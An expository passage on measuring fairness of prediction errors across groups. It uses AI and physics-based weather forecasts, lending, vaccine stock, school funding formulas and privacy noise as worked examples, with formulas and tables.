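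Showing that predictions are equally accurate for two groups requires a different test. The analyst first decides how large a gap would be tolerable, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. With the 90% interval usual for this test, showing that two groups differ by less than 5 percentage points at 80% accuracy takes about 350 people in each group, even if their measured accuracies are identical. Most tests of small groups include far fewer people.

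*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two policies for handling inconclusive results when a model must reach some minimum accuracy in every group. An optimist presumes that the model is good enough until the data show otherwise, while a pessimist presumes that it is not until the data show that it is. Suppose the minimum is 70% and the model is right for 12 of 20 people in a group, which gives an interval from about 42% to 78%. Because the interval includes 70%, the optimist approves the model and the pessimist rejects it.

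The optimist's rule rewards developers for testing fewer people from a group, because a smaller test is less likely to reveal a failure. In experiments on standard datasets, Himmelreich and colleagues found that more data usually improved the score under this rule, but the extra data was also used for training, which made the models better. The pessimist's rule gives developers a reason to collect data, but it can block a good model. A model that is right for 16 of 20 people fails the 70% minimum because its interval extends down to 65%. The pessimist's rule is easier to defend for medical or criminal-justice models, where an undetected failure could do serious harm.

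Neither rule permits leaving small groups out, but Herlihy and colleagues note that analysts often drop them or merge them into a category called "other", whose members may have little in common. Analysts also commonly multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the groups that most need protection. If the limit on the weighted gap is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member.

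The best remedy is to test more people from the small groups, even if the test set then no longer mirrors the population. Suppose the test set is limited to 1,000 people and a minority makes up 2% of the population. A random sample would contain about 20 of its members, which gives a standard error of 9 percentage points at 80% accuracy. Choosing 500 people from the minority and 500 from everyone else gives a standard error of 1.8 points for each group at the same accuracy. The analyst can still calculate the overall average by weighting the two results by each group's share of the population.

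## Comparing error where some cases are harder to predict: weather forecasts

A gap in error between two groups can be far too large to be due to chance and still have little to do with the quality of the model, because some cases are harder to predict than others. Anyone can guess tomorrow's temperature in Singapore to within a few degrees from the calendar alone. In Winnipeg in January, the same kind of guess could easily be 15 degrees off.

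Irreducible noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. Under squared loss, a group's error is the sum of this noise and an avoidable part, which comes from the model's bias and from how much its predictions vary when it is retrained. Suppose a model has a mean squared error of 6 in one region and 4 in another, and the noise is 5 in the first and 1 in the second. The avoidable error is then 1 in the first region and 3 in the second, so it is higher in the region where the total error is lower. The test set measures only the total error in each region, not how much of it is avoidable.

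Nobody can measure the noise directly, because that would require the best possible model. Analysts therefore compare a model's error in each place with the error of a simple rule or a rival model there, since both face the same difficulty.

### Skill relative to a simple rule

Suppose temperatures in region A vary around the normal for the time of year with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, and the forecasts have an RMSE of 2.4 degrees. In region B the standard deviation is 1.5 and the RMSE is 1.2. By raw error, region A looks twice as badly served. But a forecaster who always predicted the local normal would have an RMSE equal to the standard deviation, so the model improves on that rule far more in region A. A skill score expresses the improvement:

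skill = 1 − RMSE² / (RMSE of the simple rule)²

This gives 1 − 5.76 / 64 = 0.91 for region A and 1 − 1.44 / 2.25 = 0.36 for region B. A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the rule scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. Some researchers leave out the squares, which gives scores of 0.70 and 0.20 for the same forecasts, so a skill score is hard to interpret without its formula. Penn State's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy* lists absolute error and skill compared to climatology (the local average) as common ways to track forecasts.

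The baseline has to be the average for the time of year. Suppose a city's normal temperature varies over the year with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and daily weather varies around that normal with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. A forecast with an RMSE of 3 degrees is no better than predicting the normal temperature for the date, but its skill measured against the annual average is 1 − 9 / 109 = 0.92.

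Another common rule is persistence, which assumes that tomorrow will differ from normal by as much as today does. If departures from normal have a correlation of r from one day to the next, the mean squared error of persistence is 2(1 − r) times their variance. With r = 0.7, that is 38.4 in region A and 1.35 in region B. The model's skill against persistence is then 0.85 in A and −0.07 in B, so persistence is slightly more accurate than the model in B. ForecastWatch finds the lowest skill against persistence in the tropics, especially in northern South America, India and Southeast Asia, because temperatures there change little from day to day.

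Meteorologists also use the anomaly correlation. An anomaly is a departure from the normal for the date, and the measure is the correlation between the forecast anomalies and the observed ones. Let s be the standard deviation of the forecast anomalies, S that of the observed ones and ρ their correlation. Then

RMSE² = s² + S² − 2ρsS + (mean signed error)²

If the forecasts have no systematic bias, their mean squared error is smallest when s = ρS. The error is then S²(1 − ρ²), and the skill score is ρ². The correlation doesn't depend on bias or on how widely the forecasts vary, so a forecast that is always 5 degrees too warm can still have a correlation of 1.

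| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of temperature | 8 | 1.5 |
| RMSE | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Skill against the local normal | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| The same without squares | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Skill against persistence (r = 0.7) | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| Anomaly correlation (ideal s, no bias) | 0.95 | 0.60 |

None of these scores isolates the irreducible noise, because variable weather can still be predictable. Winter temperatures in a northern city swing widely, but large weather systems cause those swings, and forecasters can track them for days. The smaller swings in a tropical city depend more on thunderstorms that form within hours. If 1.2 degrees is the lowest error achievable in region B, then no model could score above 0.36 for skill there.

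### Six AI models scored by raw error

Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, compared raw forecast error across places. Their software groups the points of a global forecast grid by country or territory (231 groups), subregion (23), national income (4), and land or water (2). They applied it to six AI models that learned to forecast from records of past weather: GraphCast, Keisler, Pangu-Weather, Spherical CNN, FuXi and NeuralGCM. The forecasts started every 12 hours throughout 2020 and ran up to ten days ahead, on a grid with points spaced 1.5 degrees apart in latitude and longitude.

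They scored forecasts of two quantities that meteorologists use as standard tests. One is the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, where the air pressure is 850 hectopascals. The other is the geopotential at 500 hectopascals, which describes the pattern of high and low pressure about 5.5 kilometres up. The true values came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

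For each way of grouping, Masi and Balestriero computed every group's RMSE, then the largest gap between any two groups and the variance across groups. The variance gives every group equal weight, so a Pacific island counts as much as Canada. Both measures grew steeply with lead time, especially after three days. The table shows the largest gap in temperature error between income groups, in kelvins, which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

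| Model | 12 hours | 2 days | 5 days | 7 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 2.06 |
| Keisler | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 2.06 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Spherical CNN | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| FuXi | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.60 |
| NeuralGCM | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 1.31 | 2.07 |

Countries differed more than income groups did. At ten days, the largest gap between two countries was 3.9 kelvins for FuXi and between 4.5 and 5.0 for the other models. Small countries with extreme errors could have caused these gaps, so Masi and Balestriero removed outlying groups with an automatic method and repeated the analysis. The gaps still grew in much the same way.

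Some of this growth would occur even if a model were equally good everywhere. As the lead time increases, the correlation ρ between the forecast and the actual weather falls towards 0, leaving only s² + S² in the formula for RMSE². A forecast that still varies as much as the actual weather then has an RMSE of about 1.41 times the local standard deviation, which is 11.3 degrees in region A and 2.1 in region B. The gap has grown to 9.2 degrees, although both forecasts are equally useless.

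This also complicates the ranking of the models. Masi and Balestriero found that Spherical CNN and Keisler were generally the least fair, NeuralGCM was the fairest at short lead times, and FuXi was the fairest from about a week onwards. FuXi's advantage appears suddenly. Its gap between income groups matches GraphCast's at 120 hours, but at 132 hours it is 0.80, compared with 0.86 for GraphCast. FuXi uses three models for successive ranges of lead time, so the change is probably due to a switch from one to the next.

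A smoother forecast could produce the same advantage. *Scale-dependent analysis of the accuracy-activity trade-off in AI weather forecasts* warns that training on mean squared or mean absolute error can make forecasts overly smooth, and FuXi's developers trained it on mean absolute error. Once a forecast contains no information about the coming weather, replacing it with the local average cuts its RMSE from 1.41 standard deviations to 1. In the two-region example, the gap would shrink from 9.2 degrees to 6.5. FuXi may therefore score well on fairness partly because it predicts smaller swings.

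At 12 hours, Keisler, Pangu-Weather, Spherical CNN and NeuralGCM predicted temperature worst in low-income territories. But by 48 hours, error rose with income in all six models for both quantities, and the disparity kept growing after that. Masi and Balestriero describe this as a bias against high-income countries.

Neither of their two measures would have revealed the reversal, because neither shows which group has the worse forecasts. NeuralGCM's largest gap in temperature error was 0.05 kelvins at 12 hours and 0.08 at 48 hours, but the territories with the worst forecasts had changed from the poorest to the richest. Similarly, GraphCast's temperature forecasts were at first better over land and later better over water. The gap was 0.11 kelvins at three days, 0.001 at seven and 0.12 at ten, so a reader who saw only the seven-day figure would conclude that the model was equally accurate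 over both.

### The opposite result at weather stations

*Global inequalities in weather forecasts* (Linsenmeier and Shrader, 2026) found the reverse in ECMWF's physics-based forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground. Up to seven days ahead, these forecasts were much more accurate in rich countries. A seven-day forecast in a high-income country was about as accurate as a one-day forecast in a low-income country.

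Their main measure was the anomaly correlation. For each weather station and year, they subtracted the 1991–2020 normal for the date from both the forecast and the observation, then correlated the two series. They averaged the results over nearby stations, then over each country, giving more weight to places with more people. The anomaly correlation measures association, which JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide for forecasters, defines as the strength of the linear relationship between forecasts and observations. *SAFE* instead measured accuracy, or how closely the two agree in size.

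The gap in correlation between high-income and low-income countries narrowed from 0.14 in 1991–2000 to about 0.10 in 2011–2020. Forecasts improved everywhere between those decades, with the correlation rising by 0.14 in high-income countries. In 2011–2020, forecasts in low-income countries were about as good as those in high-income countries some 17 years earlier. Linsenmeier and Shrader also found large differences within countries, especially Russia, Canada and the United States, where richer regions tended to have better forecasts.

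Several differences between the two papers could explain why they disagree. Linsenmeier and Shrader tested most of them by changing one feature of their analysis at a time.

| | *SAFE* | Linsenmeier and Shrader | Result when Linsenmeier and Shrader changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Temperature and geopotential high up | Temperature near the ground | Still better in rich countries for rainfall and surface pressure |
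| True values | ERA5 | Weather stations | Still better in rich countries with ECMWF's own analysis |
| Weighting within groups | Area | Population | Still better in rich countries with all stations equal |
| Forecasts | Six AI models | ECMWF's physics model | Still better in rich countries with a US physics model |
| Measure | RMSE | Anomaly correlation | Still better in rich countries with a skill score based on RMSE |

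The skill score in the last row also divides the error by the local variation, so it does not settle the matter. Every accuracy measure that Linsenmeier and Shrader compared with income was relative in this way, except the average bias, which had no significant relationship with income. They did not report how the RMSE itself varied with income.

The choice of measure is still the most likely explanation. High-income territory includes much of the far north, where temperatures swing widely, so it resembles region A. Low-income territory lies mostly in or near the tropics and resembles region B. The same forecasts therefore have higher raw error in the rich group and lower relative accuracy in the poor one. As lead time increases and all forecasts lose their value, the gap in correlation should close because correlations everywhere approach zero, while the gap in raw error should widen because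 raw errors approach the local variation. Linsenmeier and Shrader did find that income gaps were slightly smaller at the longest lead times for temperature, and much smaller for rainfall.

Raw errors at weather stations fit this account. *Air temperature*, by the weather company meteoblue, maps the mean absolute error of two temperature datasets at more than 8,000 stations in 2018. It lists Africa, northern Europe and North America among the areas of good performance. Linsenmeier and Shrader used the same variable and the same kind of reference, but here the African disadvantage is no longer obvious. The map is weaker evidence than a comparison by income would be, since errors were high both in the Rocky Mountains, in a rich country, and in India, a poorer one.

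Linsenmeier and Shrader's seasonal forecasts are evidence that a correlation doesn't simply penalize places where the temperature varies little. For monthly temperatures up to six months ahead, correlations were highest in some tropical countries and tended to fall as income rose. Seasonal forecasts depend mainly on slow changes in the oceans, which make parts of the tropics easier to predict at that range. The tropics' disadvantage at short range therefore reflects something about tropical weather, or about the forecasts of it, beyond its small temperature swings.

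Computing both measures on the same forecasts would be the decisive test. Masi and Balestriero call the anomaly correlation the only scale-free measure in common use and say it should also be broken down by group. They chose RMSE because it resembles the losses that the models minimize in training.

### Comparing two models at the same place

Two models forecasting the same place face the same weather, so comparing their errors there removes much of the effect of difficulty without having to estimate it. Olivetti and Messori (2025) took this approach in *Whose weather is it?* to study who gains when forecasters replace a physics model with an AI model. They compared ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, with its physics model, IFS, and counted the grid points where AIFS had the lower RMSE.

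The poster for *Whose weather is it?* gives two fairness criteria. The first requires the share of improved points to be the same in high-income and low-income areas. The second requires income to be unrelated to the chance of improvement when latitude, longitude, elevation and similar factors are held fixed. Olivetti and Messori tested the second criterion on temperature, wind speed, and extremes of heat, cold and wind, using a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of improvement. AIFS was better across most regions and populations but did not fully meet either criterion. On average, it worked best in densely populated, high-income areas.

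ECMWF published its own check in December 2025. Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025), in *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, compared the two models' forecasts of near-ground temperature over summer 2025 in the northern and southern mid-latitudes. They counted the share of all grid points where AIFS was better, and then the share within four subsets, which they call masks:

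- land
- flat areas, below 500 metres
- high-income areas, where the natural logarithm of output per person exceeds 9, or about $8,100
- urban areas, where towns cover more than 5% of the grid cell

The factor for a mask is the share of points within it where AIFS is better, divided by the share of all points where AIFS is better. If AIFS were better at 70% of all points and 63% of high-income points, the factor for high-income points would be 0.9.

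AIFS was better at more than half of the points in both hemispheres, and at roughly 60% to 80% in the north. Elevation was the main influence in the north, with larger gains over flat land, and the extent of ocean was the main influence in the south. The signals for income and cities were weaker, with the high-income factor lowest of the four in the north and the urban factor lowest in the south. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues think these signals mostly reflect how AIFS performs over land in general, and say a longer test would give firmer results.

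Their method makes it hard to tell because it compares each mask with the whole domain, which is largely sea. Suppose AIFS is better at 80% of sea points and 65% of land points, regardless of income, and that half the points are at sea. The overall share is then 72.5%, and the factor for both rich and poor land is 65 / 72.5, or about 0.90. The low factor for rich land comes from the difference between land and sea, not from a disadvantage of being rich. Comparing rich land with poor land would avoid the problem.

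The check also leaves out the tropics, where many low-income countries lie. It therefore can't confirm or refute Olivetti and Messori's finding, which came from a global comparison that used more variables and controlled for location. ECMWF did show that a model's accuracy can vary with income or urban cover even when neither is an input, because both are related to geographical features that the model does use.

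A count of improved points treats an improvement of 0.01 degrees the same as one of 3 degrees. It also compares each point only with the old model's error there, so it can miss inequality that the old model already had, even when the gap widens. Suppose the old errors were 2 degrees in a rich region and 4 in a poor one, and the new errors are 1.5 and 3.9. Both regions improve at every point, which satisfies the first criterion, but the gap has grown from 2 degrees to 2.4. An analyst should report the new model's error in each group alongside its improvement over the old model.

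### When the true values are less reliable in some places

All of these comparisons assume that the reference is equally good everywhere. ERA5 gives a value for every point on Earth by combining observations with a physics model. Where there are few observations, the value depends more on the model. ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which each forecast starts, works similarly.

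Errors in the reference can make a forecast look better or worse than it is. If the forecast has an RMSE of f, the reference has an RMSE of g, and c is the correlation between their errors, then, if neither has a systematic bias,

(measured RMSE)² = f² + g² − 2cfg

Suppose the forecast's true RMSE is 2 degrees everywhere. In a region with a perfect reference, the measured RMSE is also 2. In a region where the reference has an RMSE of 1 degree and its errors are unrelated to the forecast's, the measured RMSE is 2.24. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.8, the measured RMSE falls to 1.34, and the region with the worse reference appears to get the better forecasts.

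Shared errors are a serious possibility for AI weather models because they learn from the reference. Masi and Balestriero consider ERA5 an appropriate common benchmark because all six of their models were trained on it. It may well be appropriate for ranking the models at one place, since each had the same chance to learn ERA5's mistakes. But it is less suitable for comparing places, because those mistakes are probably larger where observations are sparse. Some of the low raw error in poorer territories could come from models reproducing ERA5's mistakes.

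Linsenmeier and Shrader found signs of the same problem when comparing the hemispheres. At weather stations, the gap between forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere and those for the Northern had not narrowed substantially, although earlier research had concluded that the Southern forecasts were catching up. They suggest that forecasts and analyses had grown more alike, perhaps through better use of satellite data, but that agreement with the stations had not improved proportionally.

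Stations are an independent check, but they are unevenly spread as well. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) notes that the global south and the Asia-Pacific region have comparatively few high-quality ground observations. The stations there may not represent the rest of the country. Researchers also have to remove faulty readings. Linsenmeier and Shrader discarded runs of more than two days with identical values, and any reading more than five standard deviations from the ERA5 normal. Tightening the limit to three standard deviations made little difference.

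Scores against a model's own benchmark need particular care in regions with few observations. *FuXi Weather* (2024) reports that a machine-learning system kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 over central Africa for ten days, while ECMWF's physics forecast was skilful for only about two. That would be a remarkable gain if it held at weather stations. Russo (2026) calls the outcome of one such test "sobering". In that test, Ciira wa Maina's team built a forecasting system for Africa on GraphCast and compared it with more than 100 observatories across the continent.

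### Equal accuracy in populations that differ

Comparing any populations that differ in how predictable they are raises the same difficulty as comparing places. Equal accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be fair to them.

Suppose a bank predicts whether applicants will repay. In group X, the available information divides applicants into two equal halves, one with a 90% chance of repaying and the other with a 10% chance. In group Y, the two halves have chances of 60% and 40%. The best possible model with this information predicts the more likely outcome for each applicant, so it is right for 90% of group X and 60% of group Y. The gap of 30 percentage points does not come from a fault in the model, so equal accuracy is not necessary. It is not sufficient either, because a developer could achieve it by making the model less accurate for group X, so that it is right for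 only 60% of both groups.

A different mix of cases can even reverse the comparison.

| | Accuracy, easy cases | Accuracy, hard cases | Share of easy cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 90% | 70% | 80% | 86% |
| Group Y | 92% | 72% | 20% | 76% |

The model is more accurate for group Y on both easy and hard cases, but its overall accuracy is 10 points lower for Y because most of Y's cases are hard. An analyst can correct for this by weighting easy and hard cases equally in both groups, which gives an accuracy of 80% for X and 82% for Y. This works only if the analyst can identify the hard cases and both groups contain enough of each kind.

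### Difficulty that better data would remove

Whether such a correction is fair depends on why the cases are hard to predict. Irreducible noise is the error that remains with the available inputs, and people decide which inputs to make available. Weather is harder to forecast in a country with few weather stations, for example, but governments could build more.

Suppose weather forecasts have a mean squared error of 9 in a poor region and 4 in a rich one. The table breaks each figure down by cause.

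| Source of error | Poor region | Rich region |
|---|---|---|
| Would remain with full data and the best model | 4 | 2 |
| Missing observations | 3 | 0 |
| Faults in the model | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 4 |

An analyst who subtracts the noise that is irreducible given current data takes 7 from the poor region's error and 2 from the rich region's, which leaves both at 2. This correctly shows that the model does not cause the original 5-point gap, but missing observations account for 3 of those points. The adjusted comparison therefore suits a developer asking whether the model is at fault, while a government or donor deciding where to invest needs the unadjusted comparison and the causes of the gap.

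Linsenmeier and Shrader tried to separate the causes in real forecasts. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each country's forecast accuracy from its location and its density of weather stations and radiosondes, instruments that balloons carry through the atmosphere. Location accounted for 59.7% of the variation between countries, stations for 4.4% and radiosondes for 3.0%. In the tropics, stations accounted for 10.8% and radiosondes for 5.6%.

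These are shares of the variation among all countries, so they do not mean that new equipment would close only 7% of the gap between rich and poor countries. Location and equipment are also correlated, which makes it hard to separate their contributions with any statistical model. In two alternative models, stations and radiosondes together account for 4.5% and 6.4% of the variation.

Experiments at the UK Met Office give more direct evidence of how much another observation would improve forecasts. Linsenmeier and Shrader report that the average surface observation in Africa improves a global measure of forecast accuracy nearly eight times as much as one in Europe, and one in South America twelve times as much. Existing stations could also contribute more, because at the two main reporting times those in low-income countries typically report less than half as often as those in high-income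 countries.

Better models could reduce some of the difficulty due to location. Tropical thunderstorms are hard to predict at short range partly because of how the atmosphere behaves and partly because global models represent them poorly. Linsenmeier and Shrader cite recent work, using models detailed enough to simulate these storms, that suggests global models are part of the reason tropical forecasts are worse. Satellite data may help too. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) tested Global MetNet, an AI model that predicts rain up to 12 hours ahead. For most lead times and rain rates, its forecasts for the tropics and the global south scored higher than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts did for the mid-latitudes and the global north.

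That result shows that the earlier accuracy in the tropics was not a natural limit. It does not by itself show that the gap has closed, because it compares a new model in one region with an older model in another. The developers do report that Global MetNet closed the gap for moderate rain (2.4 millimetres an hour).

Statistical controls can hide removable difficulty, just as an adjustment for noise can. Olivetti and Messori's second criterion holds latitude and longitude fixed. If poor countries at some latitudes have worse forecasts because they have fewer stations, the controls may absorb part of that disadvantage and make the effect of income look smaller. It is better to show the gap without controls first, then add controls for physical geography, and add station density separately, so readers can see how much of the gap each removes.

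The same question comes up in lending. A bank may find that its model is less accurate for recent immigrants because their credit records are short, and classify them as hard to predict. But many of them will have paid rent for years, and the bank could ask about that.

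## Working out whether unequal error changes a decision

Rent records and weather stations cost money, and they help people mainly if a better prediction would change what somebody does. An analyst can test this by comparing what someone would do given the prediction with what they would do if they knew the truth.

Suppose protecting an orchard from frost costs a grower £200 a night, and a frost destroys £1,000 of fruit if the orchard is unprotected. Protection pays when the chance of frost is above 20%.

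| True chance of frost | Forecast chance | Grower's action | Best action | Expected loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | Nothing | Nothing | £0 |
| 25% | 15% | Nothing | Protect | £50 |
| 90% | 30% | Protect | Protect | £0 |

An error of 10 percentage points costs nothing in the first row but £50 in the second, where the forecast falls on the wrong side of 20%. The 60-point error in the last row also costs nothing.

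Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive such thresholds from costs and benefits. Let F be the net loss from acting when the event would not have happened, and M the net loss from failing to act when it does happen. If the chance of the event is r, acting improves the expected result by

r × M − (1 − r) × F = (F + M) × (r − t), where t = F / (F + M)

Acting is therefore worthwhile when r is above t. For the grower, F is £200, M is £800 and t is 20%. In one of Corbett-Davies and Goel's examples, the benefit of preventing a violent crime is twice the harm of detaining a defendant, so the threshold for detention is a 50% risk.

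The test depends on which actions people can take. A grower with no heaters gains nothing from a better frost forecast, so two growers with equally accurate forecasts may benefit unequally.

### Totals

An electricity supplier buying power for 10,000 homes needs to know only their total demand. Suppose each home uses about 10 kilowatt-hours a day, and the error in each home's prediction has a standard deviation of 3 kilowatt-hours. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so the error in the total has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 9) = 300 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3% of demand. If the standard deviation were 2 for half the homes and 4 for the other half, the standard deviation for the total would be 316, so the inequality between homes makes almost no difference to the supplier.

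This cancellation requires errors that are independent and average zero. If the errors of every pair of homes had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the total would be about 3,000 kilowatt-hours, ten times as large. If every prediction were 1 kilowatt-hour too high, the total would be 10,000 kilowatt-hours too high. The error for each home also matters if the supplier bills each home for its predicted use.

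### Thresholds

Many rules turn an estimate into a yes or no, such as a grant for households with incomes below a limit. Call the distance between a household's true value and the threshold its margin. The decision is wrong when the error carries the estimate across the threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, then

chance of a wrong decision = Φ(−margin / σ)

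Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x.

| Margin | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 2 | Below 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 3 | Below 0.01% | 0.1% |

At a margin of 1, doubling σ makes a wrong decision about seven times as likely. At a margin of 3, the chance of a wrong decision is below 0.2% for both groups. At the threshold, it is 50% for both. The gap between the two columns is widest, at 16 percentage points, when the margin is about 0.7.

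A group's distance from the decision threshold can therefore matter more than its error. If one group has a σ of 0.5 and a typical margin of 0.25, roughly 31% of decisions about its members are wrong. For another group with twice the error but a margin of 2, only 2.3% are wrong.

Mistakes are most common near a threshold, but they may also do the least harm there. The grower's expected loss from a wrong decision is £1,000 × |r − 0.2|, where r is the true chance of frost, so the loss is only £10 when that chance is 21%. But a household that is wrongly refused a grant loses all of it, however close its income is to the limit.

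This difference determines whether harm grows with the standard deviation, σ, or with the variance, σ². If people are spread evenly around the threshold, the number of wrong decisions is proportional to σ. If the harm from each mistake also grows with the margin, the total harm is proportional to σ². Doubling σ then doubles the number of mistakes and quadruples the total harm. The same reasoning applies when many users with different thresholds rely on a single forecast, so squared error is a sensible default when nobody knows exactly how people will use a prediction.

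### Stocks and capacity

A clinic must order vaccine before it knows how many people will come. Let b be the cost of each missing dose and h the cost of each leftover dose. Suppose the forecast is unbiased and true demand follows a bell curve around it with standard deviation σ.

One more dose saves b if demand exceeds the stock and wastes h if it does not. The clinic should keep adding doses until b × (chance of a shortage) equals h × (chance of no shortage). This gives

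stock = forecast + zσ, where Φ(z) = b / (b + h)

With φ(z) for the height of the standard bell curve at z, the average quantities are

average shortage = σ × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

average surplus = σ × [φ(z) + zΦ(z)]

Multiplying the shortage by b and the surplus by h, then adding, gives

expected cost = σ × [(b + h)φ(z) + z((b + h)Φ(z) − b)]

The last term is zero because (b + h)Φ(z) = b. What remains is

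expected cost = (b + h) × φ(z) × σ

The cost is proportional to σ, so a region whose forecast errors are twice as spread out pays twice as much, even though its forecasts are right on average and it orders the best possible amount of stock. Suppose a missing dose costs £9 and a leftover dose costs £1, so that z is 1.28.

| | Region A, σ = 100 | Region B, σ = 200 | Region B with A's reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
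| Doses ordered above the forecast | 128 | 256 | 128 |
| Chance of a shortage | 10% | 10% | 26% |
| Average shortage, in doses | 4.7 | 9.5 | 31.6 |
| Average surplus, in doses | 133 | 266 | 160 |
| Expected cost | £175 | £351 | £444 |

If a national planner gives every region the same reserve, which may look like equal treatment, the average shortage in region B is almost seven times that in region A (last column). Patients in region B then bear more of the loss, whereas with the right reserve for each region, most of the loss is wasted doses, which the health service pays for.

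Sharing stock reduces the cost because the two regions' errors partly cancel when added. If both regions drew on one warehouse and their errors were independent, the combined σ would be √(100² + 200²), or about 224. The expected cost would be £392, compared with £526 for two separate stocks.

### Funding formulas with floors and caps

Errors that average zero can still cause a systematic gain or loss if the rule that uses the estimate is not linear. Suppose a council pays a school district £1,000 for every pupil in need above the first 100. A district with exactly 100 pupils in need should receive nothing. If the estimate is equally likely to be 80 or 120, the district receives nothing half the time and £20,000 the other half, an average of £10,000.

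A cap has the opposite effect. If the council pays £1,000 for every pupil in need up to a maximum of 100, the same district should get £100,000, but it will get either £80,000 or £100,000, an average of £90,000. In both cases the estimate is right on average.

By Jensen's inequality, the average payment is at least as high as the payment for the average estimate when the graph of the payment rule bends upwards, as at a floor, and no higher when it bends downwards, as at a cap. For a district exactly at the bend, with errors that follow a bell curve, the average gain or loss is 0.4 × σ × the payment per pupil, so a district with twice the σ gains or loses twice as much. Under an all-or-nothing cut-off, error can only help a district that does not qualify and only hurt one that does.

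Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, give a formula for rules that curve smoothly. For a rule f, a true value x and an error e,

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + f′(x) × e + ½ f″(x) × e²

When the errors average zero, the middle term also averages zero, and the last term averages half the curvature f″(x) times the variance of the error. For example, take the rule f(x) = x² and a true value of 10. Errors of +2 and −2 give results of 144 and 64, which average 104 instead of 100. The formula gives the same excess, ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. A straight-line rule has no curvature, so the errors cause no systematic gain or loss.

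Statistical agencies such as the US Census Bureau add random noise to published counts to protect people's privacy. One federal programme distributes about $6.5 billion among school districts in proportion to their number of children in poor families, weighted by spending per student. In simulations with noisy counts, small districts typically received too much and large ones too little, and some districts in New York State lost up to $42,000. *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data* (Pujol, Hay and colleagues, 2019) had already found that strong privacy noise could affect some groups more than others.

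A floor at zero is a likelier cause of small districts' gains than the curve of the funding formula. A count of children cannot be negative, so software may replace negative counts with zero. If a district has 2 poor children and the noise is +5 or −5, such software will report 7 or 0, an average of 3.5 rather than 2. The curve probably does not explain the gains, because with equal noise and equal weights the formula would slightly favour districts of above-average size.

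Fioretto and colleagues call a release of data fair if the average error in the payment is the same for every district. By that definition, a straight-line rule is always fair. But a school that receives £20,000 too little this year may have to dismiss a teacher, even if it can expect £20,000 too much in some later year. So the spread of the errors matters to anyone who can't save or borrow to even them out.

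### Scarce places

When places are limited, an error in estimating one person's need can deprive another person of a place. Suppose a programme has room for the neediest 10% of a population made up of two equal-sized groups. True need follows the same bell curve in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error in the estimates of need has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second.

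If the programme ranks people by these raw estimates, it selects about 7% of the first group and 13% of the second. The estimates have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12 in the first group and √(1 + 1) = 1.41 in the second, so more of the very high estimates come from the second group, and many of those are high partly by luck.

If the amount of noise in the estimates is known, a programme can allow for it by shrinking each estimate towards its group's mean, much as empirical Bayes does with the results of small groups. The weight on a person's own estimate, called its reliability, is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 in the first group and 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 in the second. An estimate of 2 becomes 1.6 in the first group and 1.0 in the second. The shrunken estimates have standard deviations of 0.89 and 0.71, and the order of the groups' selection rates reverses.

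| Ranking | Selected, σ = 0.5 | Selected, σ = 1 | Average need of those selected | Chance for a person with need of 2, σ = 0.5 | Same chance, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 7% | 13% | 1.36 | 78% | 65% |
| Equal rates for both groups | 10% | 10% | 1.41 | 87% | 57% |
| Shrunken estimates | 13% | 7% | 1.42 | 93% | 48% |

The last two columns show the chance of getting a place for a person with a true need of 2, who is among the neediest 2 or 3% of either group. Under all three rankings, that chance is lower in the group with noisier estimates, even when that group gets more places overall. Ranking by shrunken estimates selects the neediest intake overall, but it gives people with a true need of 2 in the noisier group less than a 50% chance of a place.

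Models often produce the last row without anyone intending it. Training on squared error pushes a prediction towards the average outcome for people with the same inputs, so a model that can tell the groups apart will shrink its predictions more towards the group average for the group whose outcomes are harder to predict from those inputs.

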